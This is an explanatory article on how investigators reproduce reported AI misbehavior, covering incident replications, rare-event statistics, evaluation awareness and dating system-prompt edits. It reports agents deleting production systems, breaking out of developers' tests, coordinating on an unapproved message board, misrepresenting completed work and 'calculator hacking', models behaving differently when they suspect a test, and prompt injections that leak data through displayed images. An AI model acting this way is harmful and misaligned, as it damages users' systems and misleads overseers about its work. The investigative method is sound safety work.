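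Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between the five models explained 2%. This suggests that time spent recovering the environment will usually help someone reproduce a report more than time spent trying another current model, though Replit was an exception. The relevant detail can be as small as one configuration line, as a replication of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed. In that incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unapproved message board. The researchers ran 70 agents and made the task impossible for half of them. When the configuration line listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help on it. When the line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted, even though the board was still running.

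A different kind of experiment showed that a detail can suppress a behavior. In replications that a model had nearly always failed, the team added a note after each tool output. A neutral note left the harm rate between 83% and 98%. When the note named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. The Larkspur testers could have had such a note without knowing it if the company had added a warning to its tool outputs after the complaint.

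The main weakness is that two careful people can rebuild the same report differently. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 of the incidents without seeing the existing versions. The two sets produced similar amounts of harm overall, in 11 of 30 incident sessions for one and 11 of 33 for the other. But they agreed on whether a given incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases, about what coin flips would give. The average result of many replications is therefore much more trustworthy than the result of a single one, which is all an investigator of the Larkspur case is likely to have.

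### Why 51 replications failed at first

Wang and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of the 51 failures and decide whether the model or the replication had prevented the harm. If it was the model, the team ran older and weaker models on the unchanged replication. If it was the replication, the team could change it within strict limits and run it again.

In 23 cases, the harm appeared when an older or weaker model ran the same replication unchanged. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, repeated a crypto agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that these reports describe mistakes that current models no longer make. That conclusion is a little too strong, because 15 sessions without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 20%.

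Reproducing the misbehavior with a weaker model also provides little evidence about the original agent. Few reports name the model, and the researchers didn't choose these models to match the ones in the incidents. If Llama-3.1-8B sends too much money, the situation can lead some model into that error, but an agent built on a much stronger model may never have made it. The result doesn't authenticate the report either, since a hoaxer could easily describe a mistake that a weak model would make. The investigator should run the model named in the report, if the provider still offers it, and give the results from any substitute separately.

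Another 16 incidents reproduced after the team made a permitted change to the replication and ran it again. Three of them needed more turns because the harm came at the end of a long chain of steps, and the team's framework stopped an agent after 10 to 26 turns, depending on the simulation. A tester who stops an agent early can wrongly conclude from the unfinished run that the misbehavior does not recur.

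Eight others lacked a product detail that the report had left out. In four of the attacks, the product's interface automatically displayed images in the agent's reply, and loading the image sent private data to the attacker. If a replication treats the reply as plain text, the same reply causes no harm. The images were displayed on the user's screen, and this step never entered the model's context. On each of five changed replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of its ten incident sessions, while the controls caused none in 100 sessions. This is strong evidence that the restored details mattered, at least for an older model.

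The remaining 12 did not reproduce with any model or permitted change. Seven involved agents that deleted data or cloud resources, such as versions of the Kiro outage at Amazon and of an incident in which Claude Code removed a website's production systems with `terraform destroy`. The reports give the destructive command but little of the session that led to it, so anyone replicating them has to guess what the agent had seen. In the other five, no model took the reported step. Three concerned models that broke out of a developer's own tests, and nothing in the rebuilt task gave an agent a reason to do so. The last two were prompt injection attacks, which Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized and refused. As the researchers point out, none of these failed replications shows that a report is false.

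The claimed 89% reproduction rate across the 108 replications combines several kinds of success. In the main runs, the five current models produced harm in 57 replications (53%). Adding the weaker models raises the total to 80 (74%), and adding the permitted changes raises it to 96 (89%). A replication counts as a success if any model produces harm in a single session. One harmful session is still informative because the controls were almost free of harm, but only the 32 supported replications (30%) have strong statistical evidence from current models.

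### How much a failed replication weighs

If the behavior does not recur with the context restored, an investigator can use these numbers to roughly estimate the probability that the report was fabricated. The researchers had checked their incidents against primary sources, so nearly all of the 108 replications come from genuine reports, yet 51 of them (47%) failed in the main runs. If replications of fabricated reports always failed, a failure would be about 2.1 times as likely for a fabricated report as for a genuine one (1 / 0.47). If each of the five explanations started at 20% and the other four led to failure equally often, a failure would raise the probability of fabrication to about 35%.

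Even this overstates the evidence. Some fabricated reports would reproduce, and genuine reports from social media probably fail to reproduce more than 47% of the time, because a screenshot usually comes with much less context than an incident that a company has described in detail. Both corrections push the ratio closer to 1. The result also does little to show whether the cause is missing context or rarity, because 15 sessions would catch a behavior that appears once in 200 runs only about 7% of the time.

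Reproducing the false claim separates the explanations much better than failing to reproduce it, provided the control doesn't produce the claim too. If Larkspur repeatedly makes the claim after the comic story and never after the lighthouse story, missing context explains why ten people with a bare prompt didn't see it. A silent update is no longer needed to explain their results, since the current version still misbehaves. Reproducing the claim can't prove that the posted exchange took place, so the investigator should still ask for the link or the export.

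Before spending money on many runs, an investigator can run a cheap model in the replication and tell it to follow every instruction it reads. If that model causes no harm, the replication may be missing something. This check flagged 44 of the 51 replications that failed and only 6 of the 55 that were supported or suggestive. But weaker models later reproduced the misbehavior in 23 of the 51 with no change to the replication, and the check had flagged at least 16 of those 23. A flag is therefore a reason to read the transcripts, but not enough reason to discard the replication.

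### Adding context until the behavior appears

An investigator who fails to reproduce a behavior at first will want to add a detail and try again, but the model may respond to the additions themselves. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, point out that language models lack adversarial robustness, so someone who designs an environment to elicit a behavior may be able to manipulate a model into almost anything. If it takes thirty additions to make Larkspur claim that it emailed an employer, the experiment mainly shows that those additions can produce the claim.

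The same researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to measure what makes models act in ways that people would disapprove of. Their first test environments typically produced no such behavior, so they modified them until it appeared. They describe how this can distort a later comparison, a problem they call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher keeps editing a scenario in which a model faces replacement until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior. The drop could occur even if the threat had no effect. The researcher selected the edited scenario because it had just produced a high count, and some of that count was probably luck, so almost any change would be followed by a lower count.

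In small samples, chance alone can make part of a conversation appear to cause a misbehavior. Suppose Larkspur makes its false claim in 5% of runs, whatever the earlier conversation contains. An investigator tries 20 versions of the conversation, all including the comic story, ten times each. Any one version has about a 9% chance of producing two or more false claims, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 83%. If one does, the investigator keeps it, swaps the comic story for the lighthouse story and runs it ten more times. These ten runs have a 60% chance of producing no false claims. In that case the investigator would report "at least 20% with the story, 0% without it", although the story made no difference.

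The remedy is to treat the runs that led to the chosen version as exploration, leave them out of the result, and run the chosen version and its control afresh, with the number of runs fixed in advance. In this example, the new runs would probably show similar low rates for both. As a further precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their edits to an environment on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, instead of only on the combination they expected to cause trouble. For Larkspur, this means trying each edit with the comic story and the lighthouse story, and keeping it only if it makes the false claim more common on average across both.

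After a failed run, Wang and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change: removing an element that the report lacks, giving the agent more turns, or restoring a detail that the report states. They made the same changes to the control, so an addition that makes harm more likely in general affects both sides of the comparison. Restoring a reported detail is less arbitrary than inventing one, but the last version tried may still have caused harm by luck, because the team kept changing the setup and rerunning it until a model caused harm or no permitted changes remained. The clean controls make this less worrying here than it would be for a behavior that also appears without the hazard.

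Their fidelity check caught 66 of the 80 sentences they deliberately planted in the replications, but four finished replications still contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that their reports lacked. The team removed these sentences and reran the four. Agents caused harm in 27 of 57 incident sessions, compared with 27 of 59 before, so the extra pressure had made no visible difference. To check a single case, a second person who has read only the report could mark every element of the replication they can't trace to it.

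The investigator should also log every version, including those that produced nothing, with the source of each detail and the result of each run. A behavior that appeared in the only version tried is much better evidence than one that first appeared in the twentieth. When the sources lack a detail, as with the seven deletion incidents, the investigator will have to guess. Wang and colleagues suggest filling the gap in many plausible ways and running each version. If the behavior appears in most of them, the guess hardly matters. If it appears in only one, the investigator has a specific hypothesis about what the user's session contained and can check it with the user.

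## Rerunning the input and counting

The investigator chooses an input that includes as much of the original context as the sources allow, sends it many times, and counts how often the misbehavior appears. The ten Larkspur testers did this on a small scale and never saw the misbehavior. How much a count of zero rules out depends on the number of runs and how closely they resemble the original.

### What a clean batch rules out

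If a behavior appears with probability p in every run, and no run affects another, the chance that n runs all come back clean is

P(no recurrence in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A behavior that appears in 5% of runs would stay hidden through 30 reruns about 21% of the time, so 30 clean reruns are weak evidence against it. A behavior that appears in 20% of runs would stay hidden only about 0.1% of the time. To get a limit from a clean batch, the investigator looks for the rate that would produce such a batch just 5% of the time:

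(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% for 30 clean reruns and 26% for the ten Larkspur attempts. Higher rates are still possible, but any of them would produce a clean batch less than 5% of the time. For 30 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer.

Wang and colleagues use the Wilson interval for their replications of agent incidents. It keeps every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from p itself. When the observed share is zero, the condition is p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which simplifies to

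p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

This gives about 20% for 15 clean sessions and 11% for 30. The difference between 11% and the exact bound of 9.5% rarely matters. It arises mainly because 1.96 standard errors leave a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the exact calculation puts the whole 5% on one side.

The investigator's choice of which runs to pool matters more. Fifteen sessions in Wang and colleagues' study usually meant three from each of five models, so the 20% is an upper limit on the average rate across the five. Three clean sessions from one model are compatible with a rate of up to 63%. A model that failed half the time would produce three clean sessions one time in eight.

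As a check, the team reran 15 of the replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Every replication that had caused harm in the main runs caused it again, the others still caused none, and the controls caused no harm in 600 sessions. This is good evidence that the outcomes are stable for common behaviors, but a behavior that appears once in 1,000 sessions would have had only about a 3% chance of appearing in 30 reruns.

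### The number of reruns a rare behavior needs

The same formula gives the number of reruns that the investigator needs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| True rate | Reruns for a 50% chance of one sighting | Reruns for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |
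| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

Sending a short prompt through an API 30,000 times is feasible, but running 30,000 agent sessions usually isn't. Wang and colleagues' main runs totaled only 6,439 sessions.

One sighting shows that the behavior still exists but gives little information about its rate. A single hit in 200 runs is compatible with any rate between about 0.01% and 2.8%, and even ten hits in 10,000 runs leave a range from 0.05% to 0.18%. The estimate gets worse if the tester stops at the first hit. If a behavior appears in 1% of runs, a tester who stops there and reports one divided by the number of runs will report 4.7% on average. The investigator should choose the number of runs in advance and define a hit before reading any replies.

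A batch of clean runs can be strong evidence against one particular rate without being strong evidence against rarity in general. Suppose the investigator starts with each of the five explanations at 20%, sends the Larkspur prompt 3,000 times, and never sees the false claim about email. If "rare" meant exactly one in 1,000, the probability of the rarity explanation would fall to about 1.2%. If it meant one in 100,000, the probability would fall only to 19.5%, because 3,000 clean runs would be almost as likely as under any other explanation.

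### Why very rare behaviors still produce reports

A popular product has enough users that some will see a behavior ten testers would almost certainly miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It would produce one such output a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days.

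Public reports of a misbehavior are a selected sample, because they come from the people who saw it. If 10,000 people a day ask Larkspur to shorten a cover letter and one of them gets the strange reply, that person posts a screenshot and the other 9,999 have nothing to report. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the rate unless somebody knows how many people could have seen the behavior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalog probably over-represents the incidents people write about. Selection can also happen within one account. A user may regenerate the reply 40 times and post the fortieth, so it's worth asking how many attempts they made.

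The number of people exposed also determines whether clean reruns cast doubt on the report itself. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.1%. With 10,000 requests a day, as many as ten users a day could still see the false claim, so a genuine report would be unsurprising. But if the claim depended on an unusual setup that only 50 people had used, once each, the chance that any of them saw it would be at most about 5%. Clean reruns are therefore stronger evidence against reports from rare setups, provided that the investigator has restored the setup correctly, because runs with an incomplete setup measure a different rate.

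False claims by chatbots can be common enough to find in real use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used automated graders to count misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model misrepresented the work it had completed in 259 of every 100,000 replies, or one in 386. It falsely claimed to be working in the background in about 8 of every 100,000, or one in 12,000. The researchers left out conversations from business accounts, the API and users who don't share their data. The rates are averages over all kinds of requests, so a particular prompt may have a much higher rate or never produce the behavior at all.

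### 152 harmful cases, each rerun five times

Nobody knows the true rate of each publicly reported behavior. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had better material for *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* because they produced the misbehavior themselves. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Their software, AutoElicit, rewords an ordinary benchmark task up to ten times, stopping if the agent does something harmful. Language models check that each new wording is still harmless and realistic. In one case, the user asked for a new account with restricted access, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole system.

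The researchers reran 152 harmful cases five times each. The harm recurred at least once in 87.5% of the cases, and 57.6% of all reruns were harmful. If every case had the same 57.6% rate, the chance of five clean reruns would be 0.424⁵, or about 1.4%, and we would expect the harm not to recur in about two of the 152 cases. It did not recur in 19, so the rates must differ between cases.

These two percentages fit more than one pattern of recurrence rates across cases. The rates could be spread widely from near 0% to near 100%, with high rates somewhat more common than low ones, or about 12% of the cases could never recur while the rest recur about 65% of the time. Ten more runs of each of the 19 missing cases would help to tell these patterns apart, because roughly two-thirds of those cases would recur at least once under the first pattern and none would under the second.

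Some of the 19 may never have been harmful. Human annotators confirmed 79.5% of a sample of the harms that the automatic judge had flagged. If about a fifth of the 152 cases were also false alarms, those could account for all 19 that didn't recur. But the judge may also make the same mistake on every rerun, and a false alarm would then count as a recurrence.

The 87.5% is probably higher than an investigator should expect for public reports. The researchers had the exact instruction and starting state, and they had chosen wordings that produced harm within a few attempts. A screenshot from millions of conversations may show a behavior that occurs far less often. Testing the wrong system also lowers the chance of a recurrence. Jones and colleagues ran 117 harmful instructions, all confirmed by people, three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of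 the instructions produced harm at least once.

Their study also shows how a few clean runs can be mistaken for a zero rate. To make sure the rewording caused the harm, they kept only tasks with a "0% baseline harm rate" in five runs of the original wording. But five clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, so some of the harm may have come from the original tasks rather than the rewording.

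### Rerunning only the harmful step

An agent can reach a harmful decision by a long route, so an investigator who reruns the whole session is measuring two probabilities at once:

harm per session = P(agent reaches the decision) × P(harmful choice once there)

Suppose only 1% of an agent's sessions reach a step where it could delete a database, but the agent deletes it in 80% of those. Rerunning whole sessions would reproduce the deletion only 0.8% of the time, making it look like a fluke. An investigator with the full session log can instead cut the log just before the harmful step and ask the model to choose that step again.

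Wang and colleagues did this with 208 sessions that had ended in harm. They had the same model choose again five times with the context unchanged, and five times under each of several edits. Each edit changed one thing, such as removing the task's request for the harmful step, adding a warning about the hazard to an early or late tool output, repeating a rule in the user's message, or deleting text that a third party had written. They also tried a neutral note of the same length as a warning, since any added text might change the model's choice.

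An edit counted as a cause if the unchanged context produced harm in at least three of the five repeats, the edit cut the harm rate at least in half with no overlap between the two Wilson intervals, and the neutral note did not have the same effect. With five repeats with the edit and five without, the intervals separate only if the harm falls from five out of five to zero out of five, so the method will miss causes that only make a harmful choice more likely.

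At least one edit removed the harm in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 63 sessions, it was enough to remove the task's request for the harmful step or the pressure to take it. In 53, a warning worked whether it came early or late, which suggests that the agent had not noticed the hazard. In another 42 sessions, the model repeated the harmful choice in at least four of five reruns, and no edit stopped it. Only 14 sessions were "rare slips", in which the harm recurred in fewer than three of the five reruns and in none of three more. The remaining 34 fit none of these categories.

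A behavior can count as a rare slip here and still be fairly frequent. A model that made the harmful choice 20% of the time would meet the definition in nearly half of such tests, though that rate is far higher than once in 10,000 runs.

The 14 slips also don't show that rare accidents cause few public reports. A session entered this analysis only if it had caused harm in the main runs, which included about 1,600 incident sessions across all five models. If a particular accident had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in each session, the chance of it happening even once would be only about 15%. Sessions with frequent failures therefore dominate a sample collected this way. Public reports come from a much larger number of sessions, where a one-in-10,000 accident happens often. The step-level test is most useful for a report that comes with a complete log, because it can show whether the agent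 would probably have made the same choice again.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate a low rate without waiting for the behavior to appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's probability of producing the behavior in a small set of queries, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set. It focuses on the highest probabilities because a few queries usually account for most of the risk.

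Their forecast uses Q(n), the probability of the misbehavior that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by the same factor. Suppose Larkspur's developer writes 1,000 natural wordings of the cover letter request. The top 1% each produce the false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Then −ln Q(100) is 9.21 and −ln Q(1,000) is 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.56% for the worst wording in 10,000. Another step gives about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

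The team fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test set. In tests of whether Claude models would give dangerous chemical or biological instructions, they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a behavior is likely to appear after release. But each forecast depends on only ten values, so it can change a lot with the choice of test queries. The method also assumes that later users will write the same kinds of queries. The longest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test set.

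The forecast also estimates how the risk grows across many queries, while an investigator usually wants the rate for one input, which a rerun measures. The forecast can help to explain why somebody among 100,000 users saw the false claim when ten testers with one wording didn't. It can't supply the rate for the reported input, which the developer has to measure first. One way that takes little compute, which Jones and colleagues used for most of their tests, is to multiply the model's probabilities for each token in a specific reply. This gives the probability of that exact reply even if nobody has seen the model produce it, but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing, and Larkspur could claim to have emailed the employer in hundreds of different sentences.

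Importance sampling counts all of them. The researcher makes an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, samples replies from the copy, and corrects for the alteration by weighting each reply:

estimated rate = average of [1 if the reply misbehaves, otherwise 0] × P(reply under original) / P(reply under copy)

If the copy makes the false claim in 20% of replies, and each of those replies is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, the original's estimated rate is 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. The main risk is that the copy misbehaves in too few ways. If the copy always writes "I have emailed your employer" but the original usually writes "your employer now has the letter", a small sample will probably give an estimate that is much too low.

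Angell and colleagues make the copy by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. They estimated rates of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain rerunning. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the copy's weights toward the behavior, which doesn't require an example of it. They estimated events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 128 samples gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters, and many of their events were simple, such as the appearance of particular tokens, which they could verify independently. It is unclear how well the method would estimate the rate of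 a false claim by a large chatbot.

Both methods need the model's weights, so an outsider could use them on an open-weight model but not on Larkspur, ChatGPT or Claude. Developers can also use the method of Williams and colleagues, who take real conversations, remove the last reply, have a new model write a replacement, and count the misbehavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times the true rate and says the method can't measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can do a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' tests, 100,000 WildChat conversations gave an average error of 2.44 times, against 1.75 times for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-100 behavior from a one-in-10,000 behavior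 in most cases.

### Settings that differ from the product's

All these calculations assume that a rerun has the same chance of misbehaving as the original conversation. OpenAI's replay experiments show that this assumption can fail badly even with the right model and real conversations. One behavior OpenAI tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replayed conversations predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the rate in ChatGPT was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In 10,000 attempts, a tester would have a 16% chance of seeing the behavior at least once at the replay rate and a 97% chance at the ChatGPT rate.

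Williams and colleagues traced the error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any gap from the real rate had to come from the replay setup. They found that the setup caused most of their largest errors, and that without this problem the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was that their sampling pipeline differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. An outsider who calls the API instead of using the app usually knows much less about such differences than OpenAI's own staff did.

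The investigator should run the tests as soon after the report as possible, because the rate of a behavior can change while the same model is in use. Across the behaviors that OpenAI tracked, the median change in rate within one model's time in ChatGPT was larger than the median change between one model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of this.

A small change in wording can have a larger effect than any of these. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% under the worst paraphrase. That is an extreme case because it was the highest of 25, but the chance also shifted by a factor of 100 or more for other requests. An investigator should therefore copy the reported prompt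 exactly, including its typing errors.

An agent's input also includes the results its tools return. Williams and colleagues found that the best way to replay an agent's session was to have a language model imitate the tools, using the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. Another model mistook this imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources. The researchers also recommend reproducing the original tool failures, such as a lost connection, because unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior. If every tool works in the rerun, the cause may be missing.

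### Temperature zero and dependent runs

Testers often set the temperature to 0 to make a result repeatable, but a rare behavior that depends on an unlikely token should then never appear. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. With one reply per request and no random sampling, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

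An automatic judge scored the replies, and errors add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. This judge probably wrongly flagged replies much less often than that, because Olmo-3-7B had a flagged reply for only 17.9% of the same requests. Even so, a person should read every flagged reply before the investigator counts it.

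Replies at temperature 0 can still vary. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the steps can change the last digits. In standard arithmetic on most computers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the machine adds first. A server that processes many users' requests together may order its calculations differently each time. These small differences change the reply only where two tokens are almost tied, as in the border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues use to detect model changes.

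Thirty reruns at temperature 0 are therefore closer to one run than to thirty. Other kinds of dependence have a similar effect. Ten follow-up questions in the same chat share their earlier turns, and may reach the same server. Ten new chats in one account share the same memory, and some applications store a reply and return it again when they receive the same prompt. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that such a batch is worth is

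effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs in each group and r is the correlation within a group, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. Thirty runs in three chats of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 5.5 independent runs. If all thirty are clean, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 42%, not 9.5%. The cure is to start a new session for every run, turn off memory unless the reported behavior depended on it, and spread the runs over several days and accounts.

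### Reruns that look like tests

A model may also behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from six groups of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The model relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. This shows that a model can recognize these tests when asked, but not that it usually considers whether it is being tested while working.

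Monitors that read the model's reasoning give some evidence that it behaves differently when it suspects a test. In tests designed to detect scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was under evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers' graders also judged that this awareness had affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations. The study did not measure how much misbehavior disappears as a result. The effect probably matters most for behavior that a model has learned to hide from evaluators, and much less for a careless false statement like Larkspur's.

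Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of the model taking the rerun for a test, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests. An investigator who has the user's whole conversation should therefore replay all of it, without adding anything about an experiment, rather than paste a viral prompt into an empty chat. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users informally trying out what the model could do, as the ten Larkspur testers were.

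A developer who can't reproduce a report by rerunning the input can search other users' responses for signs of the same failure. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use, and describes using reasoning models to find them from users' responses. If Larkspur had told other people that it had emailed their employers, some of them would probably have replied in alarm. The developer could search for those replies and count them without having to guess what triggered the original claim.

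## Comparing dates with system prompt changes and fixes

Counted reruns measure how a system behaves on the day of the test. They can't show whether the developer changed something beforehand, as the commenters believed when they accused Larkspur's company of a quiet fix. To check that accusation, the investigator puts every dated event in order and looks for a change between the reported exchange and the clean reruns.

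### Building the timeline

The timeline should include the dates of the exchange, its first publication, each failed attempt to repeat it, and every known change to the system. The first two are easy to confuse. The Larkspur user posted her screenshot on Monday but may have taken it the previous Thursday, in which case a change on Saturday could also explain why the reruns did not reproduce the behavior. Without an export or a request identifier, the post shows only that the exchange happened no later than Monday.

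Suppose the company edited Larkspur's system prompt at noon on Wednesday. The edit could explain the clean results of the eight testers who tried the request after that, but not those of the two who tried it on Tuesday with the old prompt. Two clean runs are too few to show much, but a hundred clean runs on Tuesday would suggest that the behavior was already rare before the edit, or that it depended on context the testers didn't have.

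The investigator should record when each change started and finished rolling out, because some users get it hours or days before others, and convert every time to one time zone. Neowin (2025) reported that xAI dated the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt to about 3:15 AM PST on May 14, 2025. California is on daylight time in May, so the edit could have happened at about 10:15 UTC if xAI meant local time, or 11:15 UTC if it meant standard time. A strange reply posted at 10:40 UTC could therefore have come before or after the edit.

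### Records of dated changes

| Record | What it can date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes and changelogs | Changes the developer announced | Omit changes the developer considered minor |
| Published system prompts | Edits to the default instructions | Cover few companies, and may lag behind the live prompt |
| Status pages | Faults and their repair | The developer may add entries weeks later |
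| Archived pages | The wording of a page on the day of the capture | Nobody may have captured the right days |
| Extracted prompts | The prompt as a user got the model to repeat it | The model may summarize or alter the text |

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that it didn't announce that April's GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates from then on. If it has kept that promise, the absence of a release note is now stronger evidence that ChatGPT hasn't changed than it was in early 2025.

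Few developers publish their system prompts. The news report *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, which covered the May 2025 incident, named xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major companies it had checked that did so. Anthropic dates its published prompts, so it is easy to tell when some edits were made. For example, Willison (2025) quotes a passage that allows Claude not to apologize to a rude user and to insist on respectful treatment. Anthropic included the passage in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 and added it to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on November 19, 2025. If a user had complained on November 18 that Sonnet 4.5 apologized to someone who insulted it, a tester using the same model in the same app two days later might not have seen an apology.

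xAI publishes its prompts in a repository on GitHub, which keeps a history of every edit. In July 2025 Willison noted that the company updated the repository manually, so the date of an edit there shows when somebody published the text, which may be later than when Grok began to use it. Archived copies of a web page have a similar limit. If an archive captured a prompt page on the 3rd without a certain line and on the 9th with it, the company published the line at some point in those six days.

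If the company publishes nothing, the investigator may have to rely on extracted prompts, which users get by persuading a model to repeat its instructions. Three extractions of Grok 3's prompt from the weeks before xAI opened its repository show that such extractions can be unreliable. A page titled *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), labeled April 23, contains headings and short labels such as "Identity", and describes its contents as the prompts and guidelines "as of April 23, 2025". The GitHub user phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]* posted a version with full sentences addressed to the model. A second *Grok 3 System Prompt* page, labeled May 4, opens with almost the same sentences as phrawzty's.

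Grok probably summarized its instructions on one occasion and copied them on the other two, so comparing only the April 23 and May 4 pages could make it look as if xAI had rewritten the prompt. Even the two closer versions differ in commas and capital letters, so Grok may have tidied the text as it copied. Both of the leaked-prompt pages cite a Grok share link, which is good evidence that Grok returned those words but not that the words were its prompt. An investigator can get stronger evidence by extracting the prompt several times in new chats and trusting only the lines that come back word for word, since invented text would probably differ each time.

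### Putting the old prompt back

A prompt edit can take effect for most users within hours, while replacing the model usually takes longer. The edit doesn't change the model, so an outsider can sometimes recreate the earlier setup by sending the old prompt to the same model through the API.

The investigator needs the full text of the old and new prompts and a pinned snapshot of the model in use at the time of the report. The user's context and all settings should be the same for both prompts, including the current date if the prompt mentions one. The investigator alternates between the prompts and runs each one the same number of times, chosen in advance. Someone who can't see which prompt produced each reply should then count the replies that show the misbehavior.

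Suppose the investigator runs the Larkspur request 300 times with each prompt, and the false claim about email appears 12 times with Monday's prompt and once with Thursday's. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, so this result would be strong evidence that the edit reduced the behavior. If the claim instead appeared three times with Monday's prompt and never with Thursday's, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 25% of the time, and the investigator would need many more runs.

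A third set of runs with no system prompt can show whether the patch suppressed a habit of the model, like OpenAI's instruction against goblins, or removed a line that caused the behavior, as in xAI's account of Grok in May 2025. Without these runs, both kinds of patch give the same result.

| What happened | Rate with old prompt | Rate with new prompt | Rate with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions suppress a habit of the model | High | Low | High |
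| The developer removed a line that caused the behavior | High | Low | Low |
| The model changed, or the behavior was always rare | Low | Low | Low |

These are the simplest patterns, and a real prompt may encourage a behavior in one line and discourage it in another. If the old and new prompts differ in many places, the investigator can find the line responsible by removing one line at a time and repeating the count (ablation).

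If the behavior returns with the old prompt, the patch is probably enough to explain why it didn't recur in reruns. If it doesn't return, the old prompt may still have mattered, because the API test lacks the app's memory and filters and an extracted prompt may omit the important line. The test can't be run if the developer has withdrawn the model, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

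### GPT-4o, April 2025

The sycophancy episode is a useful test of this method because OpenAI later published a detailed timeline. OpenAI changed the system prompt before it rolled back the model.

| Date in 2025 | Event | What a ChatGPT user would have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update | Old or new model |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete | New model, original prompt |
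| Late Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI edits the system prompt | New model, edited prompt |
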